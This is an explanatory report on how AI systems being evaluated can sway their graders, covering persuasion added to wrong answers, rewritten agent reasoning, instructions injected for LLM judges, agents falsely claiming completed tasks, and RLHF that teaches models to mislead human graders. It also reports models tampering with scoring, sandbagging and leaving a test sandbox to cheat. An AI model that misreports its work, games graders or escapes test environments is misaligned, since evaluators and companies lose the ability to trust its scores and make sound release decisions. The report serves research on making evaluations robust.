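# Protecting capability evaluations from persuasion by the system being evaluated

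## How a tested system can influence its own score

A capability evaluation is meant to find out what an AI system can do, such as repairing faulty software or answering graduate-level biology questions. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. The two can give different results because a system may be able to do something that it rarely does. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes between them.

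In every such test, a grader turns a record of the system's work into a score. The grader can be a person, a program or a large language model (an "LLM judge"). Most graders read text, and the tested system wrote much of that text, including remarks on how well the work went. If those remarks change the score when the work is the same, the evaluation has partly measured how the system presents itself. Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses, since jurors often cannot check an expert's work and have to judge it from what the expert tells them.

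### What hangs on the score

AI companies have tied release decisions to these scores. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual arrangement. A company names capability thresholds in advance, tests each model against them, and adds safeguards if the model reaches one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared a dozen companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also lists conditions under which companies commit to stop deploying a model.

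Some of these decisions depend on a low score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an earlier model the company had judged safe enough to release. In such cases, the dangerous errors are those that lower the new model's score.

Companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators to test their models' capabilities. These evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). These limits give them more reason to depend on the model's own account of what it did.

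A system's score can depend heavily on which attempts the grader accepts, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated on a number of tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it left them out. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and instead used other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A system that persuaded a grader to give wrong verdicts would distort the result in the same way, although this case involved cheating rather than persuasion.

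### From a task to a number

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of an evaluation. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and criteria for success. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task. Evaluators usually do several runs because a model's output varies. The transcript is the full record of a run, including what the system observed and did, its reasoning trace (the reasoning it writes out before or between actions), and its final answer. The end state is the state of the environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the end state is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

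The grader marks each run, and the evaluator combines the marks into a score that depends heavily on the method used. If a system succeeds in 75% of runs, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Evaluators call the second measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and it suits questions about what a system can do at all. But if the grader wrongly marks a single failed run as a success, pass@k can count a failed task as passed.

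Programs are well suited to grading tasks whose results can be checked clearly. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, the system tries to fix a reported fault in real software, and a program then runs the software's test suite on the repaired version. This kind of grading is fast and repeatable but brittle. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen.

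No such program exists for research reports or legal advice, so evaluators use an LLM judge with a written list of criteria. The International Network's guide recommends checking the judge's marks against human marks on a representative sample. Human experts remain the standard for the hardest material, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use them to calibrate the LLM judge and leave most of the grading to it. Many evaluations combine grading methods. In a customer-service test, for example, a program can confirm that the refund went through while an LLM judge rates the explanation.

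A program that looks up the reservation in the database returns the same mark whatever the closing message contains. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, at the expense of what they wanted to know. The abilities that matter most for safety decisions, such as planning a long piece of research, often require a person to read and judge the work.

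### Where the system's words reach the grader

The most obvious way a tested model can influence its score is through its final answer. In *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, Lermen and Kvapil (2023) describe the basic setup, in which the tested model answers a question and a second model grades the answer after reading it alongside the question and sometimes a reference solution. The grading model sees everything in the answer, including any comments the tested model makes about the answer's quality. When the task is to write an essay, the evaluator cannot withhold the answer from the grading model, because the essay itself is what has to be graded.

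Evaluators give graders a system's reasoning traces because they expect them to make grading more accurate, but the traces can mislead the grader. In an example from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a web agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting March 30, but it clicked March 31 instead. The researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning to claim that the system had confirmed March 30. The LLM judge then changed its verdict from failure to success, even though the click and screenshots were unchanged.

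Agents also report on their work outside the reasoning trace. A programming agent may end with a message about what it fixed, and it may repeat those claims in code comments or a notes file. A grader who opens only the final files may therefore still read the agent's description of its own work.

In a live conversation, the system can adapt what it writes to the other party's reactions. Tests of customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer, and the quality of the exchange is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If a human evaluator conducts the conversation and also grades it, nobody can withhold the system's words from the grader, who has already read them.

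The least visible way a system can influence its score is through summaries of its transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that long runs produce more text than people can read. Evaluators use "scanners", programs or language models that search transcripts for patterns. *Transect* (2026), a tool for inspecting long runs, combines scanners that copy out recorded facts, such as the number of tool calls, with scanners in which a language model classifies the agent's behaviour. The scanner in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) writes one-sentence summaries of a model's reasoning and answer. A person who reads only the summary cannot tell which parts rest on the system's actions and which on its claims. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt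 (2026) found that the model they used to analyse transcripts often uncritically adopted the agent's perspective.

### The persuasion effect

To say exactly what has gone wrong in these cases, it helps to split the record of a run in two. Let W be the work: the actions, the observations and the end state, along with whatever the task asked the system to produce. Let D be the self-description: anything the system says about the quality, progress or meaning of that work. A grader J takes both and returns a score J(W, D), for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. The persuasion effect of replacing D with another self-description D' is

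J(W, D') − J(W, D).

Human graders and LLM judges may score the same work differently each time, so J here means the average score over repeated gradings. The difference for a whole evaluation is the average of the differences over its runs. That average can hide changes in individual scores, since gains on failed runs may cancel losses on successful ones.

Testing whether an agent's description of its work affects its score requires holding the work itself fixed, which is harder than it sounds. *Gaming the Judge* first ran two live agents, one told to report problems faithfully and the other told to sound confident. The two succeeded about equally often, yet LLM judges credited the confident agent with far more successes than it had. But an instruction about style can also change what an agent does next, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the description. The study therefore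 took finished runs, each a sequence of observations, reasoning and actions, and rewrote only the reasoning. Any systematic change in the verdict then had to come from the rewritten reasoning.

A shielded grader is one for which

J(W, D) = J(W, D') for any two self-descriptions D and D' that add no checkable evidence.

A grader shielded from persuasion should disregard a system's remarks about its answer unless they contain evidence the grader can check. Suppose a system is asked whether 8,051 is a prime number, it answers that it is not, and the grader has no answer key. The system might add that it checked the result with great care, or that this is only its best guess. The grader should give the same mark in both cases. But if the system adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the grader can multiply the two numbers and confirm the answer, so ignoring the remark would mean discarding a proof.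 If the system had offered 81 times 99 instead, the product would be 8,019 and the remark should earn nothing.

Evidence is checkable if the grader can confirm or refute it without relying on the system's word. Once confirmed, it belongs with W, wherever it appears in the transcript. A single paragraph of a reasoning trace can contain both a valid derivation and text promoting it, so an evaluator cannot separate W from D simply by deleting one part of the file.

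The definition is hard to apply in some cases because what a grader can check depends on the grader's skill and time. A forty-page proof is evidence to a specialist, but to anyone else it may be little more than an impressive-looking document. Shielding also loses useful information if a system's expressions of doubt tend to accompany its mistakes. That loss seems acceptable in a capability evaluation, because the tested system controls the signal and could express confidence just as easily. A grader that fails every run satisfies the equation perfectly, so shielding is useful only if the grader is also accurate.

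### Neighbouring problems

In tampering, the system interferes with the scoring itself. A 2025 note from NIST, the US standards institute, describes models that modified the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the answers used to check their work. In the notation above, modifying the scoring code replaces J with a different grader, and a stolen answer makes W look like an achievement when it isn't one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts a severe case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. Withholding D does not protect against any of this. It may even make cheating harder to detect, because evaluators search transcripts for it and the reasoning trace is one of the places where it shows.

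Hidden instructions are closer to persuasion. The answer contains text that an LLM judge may treat as a command, such as an order to award the highest mark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) treats instructions and persuasion separately. The researchers appended to wrong answers either text posing as an instruction to the judge or a plain assertion that the answer had passed a careful check. One addition did both, so the two can overlap. With either kind of text, the equation for a shielded grader no longer holds, but the remedies differ. An instruction fails if the judge reliably treats the answer as material to assess, whereas a false assertion can still mislead such a judge. The assertion can also mislead human graders, though they have little reason to follow the instruction.

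A system is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. The work itself gets worse, so the change is in W, and even a perfectly shielded grader will accurately record the low score. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) notes that decision-makers then read that score as evidence that the capability is absent.

The ability to recognise a test does not by itself change a system's score. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on an accuracy measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A system that recognises a test might use that knowledge to sandbag, cheat or write for the grader, or it might not use it at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language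 Models* (2026) cites findings that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently.

A system can persuade an evaluator without this awareness and without intending to mislead. In the rewriting experiment, the agents' reasoning was edited only after their runs had finished, and the verdicts still changed. NIST takes a similar view of cheating, holding that a measurement's validity depends on whether the result departs from the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model "meant".

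A system's remarks about its own work can raise or lower its score. Lermen and Kvapil had models write deceptive plans and then rate them for deception from 1 to 5. Adding a remark that the plan did not count as deceptive lowered the average rating from 3.08 to 2.92 with GPT-3.5-turbo and raised it from 2.92 to 3.29 with GPT-4. With only 24 questions, these shifts may be noise, but a grader could plausibly take such a remark as reassurance or as grounds for suspicion. Modesty can also lower a score. If a new model hedges where its predecessor sounded sure, an unshielded grader may rate it as weaker at biology when the two are equally able, and the company may release it because of that comparison.

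## How language models used as graders are swayed

In the earliest tests, researchers gave the judge orders. Besides the deception ratings described above, Lermen and Kvapil had models rate ten short texts about fruit for humour, from 1 to 5. When GPT-3.5-turbo did the grading, inserting a request for a high mark into the text raised the average from 2.9 to 4.1. The same request barely changed GPT-4's average, which went from 2.1 to 2.0. But a different insertion, which blurred the line between the text and the grading task, brought all ten of GPT-4's ratings to 5. On fifteen arithmetic puzzles, a similar trick raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 8 correct answers to 14.

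These small demonstrations left open a more ordinary case, in which the tested system gives the grader no commands and simply describes its own work in flattering terms. Two larger experiments have since measured the effect of such descriptions.

### Rhetoric added to wrong answers

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, chose mathematics because persuasive language doesn't make a solution more correct. They took up to 100 questions from each of six problem sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to university level. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate mistakes in calculation, logic or notation, and the researchers checked that the argument in every solution could still be followed. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, first as written and then with a persuasive remark added, so the change in score is a persuasion effect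 as defined earlier.

They tried seven techniques, which they grouped under Aristotle's appeals to reason, emotion and character. The table gives results for four of the judges: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. With six problem sets, that makes 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | What the added remark does | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 cases |
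|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims the judge approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Authority | Claims an expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair treatment in return for effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Presents agreement as part of the judge's role | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
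| Flattery | Praises the judge's insight | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship and sincere effort | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The fourth column shows the averages Hwang and colleagues published, which leave out every case where the technique failed. The last column averages their published changes over all 24 cases. Across all of these cases, appeals to pity and to the majority lowered the solution's score on average.

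The effects are small. The percentages are relative to the original score, so a 3.2% rise on a typical score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. The largest effect among these four judges was on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose average score on competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the remark appealed to consistency. The judges' leniency was a bigger problem, since these wrong solutions averaged between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5 without any persuasion. Some of that partial credit was legitimate, because the judges also had to consider clarity and completeness. A tenth of a point matters mainly when an evaluator compares two models whose scores are close, or when the effects add up.

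The effects of different persuasion techniques seem to add up. Hwang and colleagues combined the techniques in pairs, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as judge. Consistency and identity together raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6% depending on the problem set, and on every set this was more than the sum of their separate effects. Combined techniques may be closer to a real self-description, because people praising their own work rarely use only one technique at a time.

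The same judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, seeing each pair in both orders. Without persuasion, solution A won 36% of the comparisons, solution B won 41%, and the rest were ties. After an appeal to consistency in A's favour, A won 42% and B won 40.5%. Pairwise comparison therefore does not remove the effect of persuasion, although in this test nearly all of A's gain came from comparisons that had been ties.

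Beyond the smallest sizes, larger judges were not reliably harder to sway. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the appeal to consistency raised scores by 5.3% to 10.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model, by 1.6% to 3.4% with the 14-billion model, and by 3.0% to 5.4% with the 72-billion model. Very small models were much easier to sway. In one case, a claim that an expert had checked the work raised the score from a one-billion-parameter model by 53%.

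Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges were vulnerable, but the scores GPT-4o gave rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set. The claim that most people agreed lowered them on all six sets, by as much as 6.5%, perhaps because GPT-4o treated it as a warning sign. This is still a failure, since a grader shielded from persuasion would not have changed its scores in either direction, but a system trying to inflate its score would gain little.

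Instructing the 14-billion-parameter judge to ignore persuasion did not help much. It weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but not of those to reciprocity and identity. Asking the judge to reason before giving a score tended to make the problem worse, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its justification. The researchers tried both remedies on only one judge and one problem set, so the results are weak evidence about other models.

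### Rewritten reasoning traces

An agent's account of its own run has more room to mislead a judge than a mathematical solution does, because the judge has to work out what happened from a long transcript, while a solution puts everything the judge needs on the page. The rewriting experiment in *Gaming the Judge* used 800 transcripts of web agents working on 659 tasks, such as booking, shopping and looking up information. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in failed runs step by step, using only what the agent could have known at each step. The actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine judges that could read images then decided whether each run had succeeded.

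Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the style. One made the agent sound confident and competent, the other slow and reflective, and neither could add claims about what had happened. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for difficulties that never occurred, or quietly redefining the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

The main measure is the judgement flip rate. It is the probability that a judge who had correctly failed a run passes it after the rewriting:

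judgement flip rate = P( J(W, D') = success | J(W, D) = failure )

The share of caught failures that flip differs from the change in the false positive rate, which is the share of all failed runs that a judge marks as successes. With the original reasoning, GPT-4o wrongly passed 29% of failed runs. With invented progress added, it also passed 42% of the failures it had previously caught. Those flips alone would have raised its false positive rate by about 30 points, but the rate rose by 27 because a few verdicts flipped the other way. GPT-4o then passed more than half of the failed runs. The increase of "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract refers to relative rises of this kind.

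An error of that size can make equally able systems look very different. Suppose two agents each succeed in 40% of their runs, and GPT-4o recognises 92% of those successes, as it did in the study. It would credit the first agent with about 54% of its runs if that agent reports plainly, and the second with about 70% if that agent invents progress in its failed runs. The study found a gap of similar size in a live test of a plain and a confident agent, where GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points.

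Invented progress raised false positive rates far more than changes of style did. A confident tone raised them by 5 to 10 points and reflective language by less, while invented progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and for GLM-4.1V, an open model. One would hope for the reverse, because a judge can check the screenshot to refute a claim that the search results are on the screen, but has no such check for a confident tone.

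The judges differed a great deal, as the figures for four of them show. F1, a common measure of accuracy, combines recall (the share of successful runs that a judge labels a success) with precision (the share of its "success" verdicts that are right).

| Judge | F1 with original reasoning | Recall | False positive rate | Rise with invented progress | Rise after a warning to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
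| o4-mini | 0.87 | 80% | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 84% | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 92% | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 91% | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have the same F1 to two decimals, yet made-up claims of progress harmed GPT-4o's judgments more than three times as much. *Gaming the Judge* concludes from such comparisons that ordinary accuracy does not predict robustness. That seems right for F1, because a judge that passes almost anything can still score well through high recall. The original false positive rate looks more informative, since among these four judges, the ones that passed the most failed runs before any manipulation were also the easiest to mislead further. Four judges are too few to establish a rule, but an evaluator choosing between judges with similar F1 should probably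 prefer the one with fewer false positives.

The labels in this experiment are good but not perfect. Labels for 300 runs came from an existing benchmark. GPT-5 labeled the other 500, after its verdicts matched one person's on a sample of 50 tasks.

### How the judges went wrong

The researchers read cases in which a judge had flipped from a correct failure to an incorrect success, and they found four recurring errors.

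The first was to trust the explanation over the evidence, as in the Beppu booking described earlier.

In other cases the judge changed what counted as success. One agent had to find cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025 and list their durations. It looked through irrelevant pages and found none. The rewritten reasoning described this as an exhaustive review showing that the operator offered no such cruises, and the judge accepted that conclusion as completing the task.

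Judges also mistook descriptions of effort for evidence that a task was complete. One agent looked at only some of the relevant results, but its rewritten reasoning emphasized how systematic the search had been, and the judge passed the incomplete output.

Finally, judges accepted excuses. An agent that was supposed to identify a hotel submitted a contact form instead. Once the reasoning included claims of login problems and website limitations, the judge accepted the form as a satisfactory workaround.

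Misread screenshots explain only part of this. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, false claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points and changed 33% of its correct failure verdicts to success. In most of these examples, the judge could have graded correctly by holding the agent to the original task, even without better vision.

### What the defences cost

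*Gaming the Judge* tested several defences that need no retraining. One was to warn the judge to base its verdict on actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. As the table shows, this more than halved the damage for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for Pixtral-12B. Another was to have the judge first write a rubric listing the key points a successful run had to meet. This helped some judges but not others.

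The next defence was to ask the same judge many times and take the majority verdict. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by about 93% in relative terms with 4 votes and by about 84% with 32. Voting worked better against a confident style, where the relative rise fell from about 23% to 15%. We would expect this if invented progress misleads the judge in much the same way each time, since voting removes random errors but not repeated ones.

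Longer reasoning helped more. When Claude Sonnet 4 could use 8,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the relative rise from invented progress fell from about 36% to 22%, and the rise from confident style fell from 23% to 12%. Even larger budgets brought less benefit. Asking for reasoning had backfired in the mathematics experiment, but the judge there was a smaller model. Claude could also use the extra reasoning to check the agent's claims against screenshots.

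Evaluators could also delete the reasoning trace, which leaves nothing to rewrite. But removing honest traces lowered recall for most judges, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini, probably because a bare list of clicks is hard to interpret. Precision hardly improved. A later section describes ways to withhold the trace with smaller losses.

Across judges, removing the trace or warning strongly against it cut the flip rate by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms, but it also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The judges with the fewest false positives under manipulation also missed the most real successes.

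Because of this pattern, the researchers think most of these defences only make the judge stricter. One can picture the judge as having some confidence in each run and passing those above a threshold. Invented progress raises its confidence in failed runs. A warning raises the threshold, so the judge rejects more of these runs, but it also rejects real successes that were only just above the threshold before. A better defence would widen the gap in confidence between real successes and failed runs, for instance by getting the judge to check each claim against a screenshot. The flip rate could then fall without a matching loss of recall.

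A strict judge isn't always the safe choice in a capability evaluation, because it may miss real successes and understate what the system can do. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct the score for them, as a later section explains. Persuasion makes this harder, because a false positive rate measured on one system's plain reports will be wrong for another system that claims progress it hasn't made.

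### Agents that claim success unprompted

In both experiments, somebody other than the agent supplied the misleading text, so one could object that real agents might not write this way. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked at 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, and found 1,730 failures. In nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by claiming to have done something it had not done, such as paying a refund. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its reasoning traces, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

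Five LLM judges were bad at telling these false successes from real ones. Advani measured this by the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result with any judge and any prompt was 0.64. The two reasoning models did no better than the other judges. With the three judges analysed more closely, agents that confidently claimed completion scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents that honestly admitted failure.

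That comparison does not keep the graded work constant, since runs that end in a false claim may differ from honest failures in other ways. In a preliminary test that came closer to doing so, Advani had the closing messages of honest failures rewritten in a confident style, and roughly 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped.

But persuasion explained only part of these judges' poor performance. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score from 0.58 to 0.64. Removing everything the agent had written raised it only to 0.61, and two of the other four judges did worse than they had with the full transcript. A judge that cannot tell from the records whether the refund went through will still judge poorly when the agent's persuasive text is removed.

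Training may be teaching models to write answers that sway graders. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training rewards the appearance of completion. It cites, but did not test, OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a controlled, synthetic setting, in which models trained on the verdicts of reasoning judges learned to produce answers that exploited the judge. The same answers did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, and the study takes this as a sign that even a judge as strong as GPT-4.1 is vulnerable. If so, a system could have learned to please judges before it is evaluated, and could sway the judge in that evaluation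 without planning to deceive it.

### Whether stronger judges will solve the problem

Most of the judges discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier, and there is a reasonable case that better models will solve the problem. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a note addressed to the evaluator and attached to the wrong answer reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model. It reversed 2.3% each for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6, and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. This is real progress since 2023, when GPT-4 could be tricked into giving ten top marks for humour.

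Two further results also suggest that stronger models make more reliable judges. *SLMJury* (2026) gave judges six different personas, including one that told them to be lenient. Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed within 0.08 percentage points across all six, while weaker judges began to accept wrong answers. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges on computer-use runs, found that larger GPT-5.6 models generally judged better than smaller ones, although the gains levelled off.

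None of these studies quite measures how much the system being evaluated can persuade its grader. The note in *To Jev or Not to Jev* was an injected instruction, not a false claim about the work. The personas in *SLMJury* came from the evaluator, not from the system being evaluated. *OSWorld-Pro* measured ordinary accuracy, which may not carry over to cases where the system tries to persuade the grader.

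*To Jev or Not to Jev* also contains good evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not predict its resistance to an injected note. Besides the four large generative judges, it tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. On ordinary pairwise and best-of-four judging, DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide were both statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but the injected note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and 49% of Mercury-Decide's.

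Newer judges with tools can also be swayed. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the full transcript and let them run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four without such a note, at 76.3%, but the least accurate when the notes contradicted the truth, at 47.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%.

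In 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, so too little investigation was not the main cause. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in the database and still marked the run as failed. Both models reversed more verdicts when they had investigated for longer. This could be because hard cases take longer and leave more doubt, but it suggests that telling the judge to look harder is not enough.

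It is less clear how far this applies to a tested system's own words. The note was presented as coming from an outside expert, and it had about half the effect when Brown and colleagues placed it inside the transcript. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success (61% versus 34% on database tasks, for example). Self-praise may therefore be less effective than the headline figures suggest. If the same asymmetry holds for self-descriptions, excessive modesty may shift scores more than boasting.

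More encouragingly, a single line telling Sonnet 4.6 that any stated verdict might be unreliable cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, a much larger relative reduction than warnings had achieved with GPT-4o. This warning had a drawback too, because the notes corrected 30% of the judge's original mistakes without it but only 12% with it. Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note was coming when they wrote the warning, so an evaluator facing an unfamiliar form of persuasion would probably do worse.

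*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judges gave the same verdicts when asked again in neutral terms, but often reversed them when challenged in conversation, especially by someone claiming authority. An evaluator who grades every run twice and finds good agreement has therefore learned little about how easily the judge can be persuaded.

On balance, stronger judges largely resist injected orders, the crudest version of the problem, and they seem to respond better to warnings. Neither this nor a high accuracy score shows that a particular judge resists false claims about the work, so the evaluator has to test that judge with altered self-descriptions. Changing the judge's inputs may also be cheaper than buying a better judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 and found that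 what a judge was shown mattered more than which judge it was. *To Jev or Not to Jev* found something similar on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairwise comparisons. Given a reference answer for each question, 11 of its 14 decision models scored between 90% and 93%, statistically level with Opus 5.5 without one.

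## How human graders are swayed by polished answers and self-reports

Evaluators check LLM judges against human graders, but those graders work under time pressure and can rarely redo the work they are grading. The developer may also have trained the model being evaluated on the approval of people much like them.

### How training on approval can teach a model to convince

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. This process can produce a persuasive model even if nobody intends it.

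Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried person approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly optimizes only the predicted approval. Because the reward model is trained on human ratings, it picks up the raters' weaknesses, such as a liking for assertive or long answers. A model that exploits those weaknesses gets more reward without getting more questions right. Its answers will probably also win approval from people, since they have the same weaknesses.

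Some simple arithmetic shows when this is likely. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, r the graders' recall and f their false positive rate. The share of answers they approve is then

A = c·r + (1 − c)·f.

Suppose half the answers are correct, and graders approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the model raises its share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, approval rises by 3 percentage points. If it instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that graders approve 50% of them, approval rises by 5 points. On harder tasks, more of the answers are wrong, so making wrong answers convincing raises approval more. Graders also find it harder to tell right from wrong, which reduces the approval gained by answering correctly.

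The formula doesn't determine whether a model will learn to solve more problems or to argue better. A small model may be unable to solve more problems, however much training it gets, but it can still learn to argue better.

### Reading and programming under time pressure

Most earlier experiments on misleading models told the model to deceive or trained it on rewards designed to produce deception. Wen and colleagues instead studied how ordinary training of a model affects its human graders, and they describe their work as the first systematic study of this effect.

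The study used tasks whose answers could be established without relying on its graders. For reading, it used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. It kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For programming, it used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed them all. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

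The researchers trained the reading model with RLHF in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models answered better. No comparable set of human ratings existed for the programming task, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. These people mostly wrote two or three simple tests. Training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

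Thirty-five freelancers then graded the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students graded the programs, with ten minutes for each program, and could run the code. The graders earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
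|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, according to the paper's table, though the abstract gives these figures as percentages. Both are relative increases of about 60%. With the task-specific reward, graders got 58.5% of the reading verdicts wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

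The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Questions in the reading task have two options, so the model must have picked the same wrong one both times, and only its argument changed. The rise of 24 points on this task is therefore close to a persuasion effect as defined earlier. Training produced these arguments, and no researcher rewrote them. The rise is about as large as the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o in *Gaming the Judge*, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

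Wen and colleagues looked at why the arguments persuaded graders. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself, for instance by starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other, and graders noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the later version's evidence was relevant and sounded authoritative. In one case it invented statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the grader cited them as the reason for agreeing. Graders could have searched the passage for the quotations, but it was several thousand words long and they had only three minutes.

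In the programming task, the model submitted code without any argument for it. After RLHF, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Graders could no longer find the mistakes by reading, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was easier to reject because it was readable. Withholding the model's statements about its work would not have helped here, because the code itself misled the graders.

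The programming result is somewhat less natural than the reading one because the researchers built the graders' habit of writing easy tests into the reward, so it's not very surprising that the model learned to pass easy tests. In defense of this choice, they show that their reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss because that reward came from ordinary users' votes and was independent of these graders.

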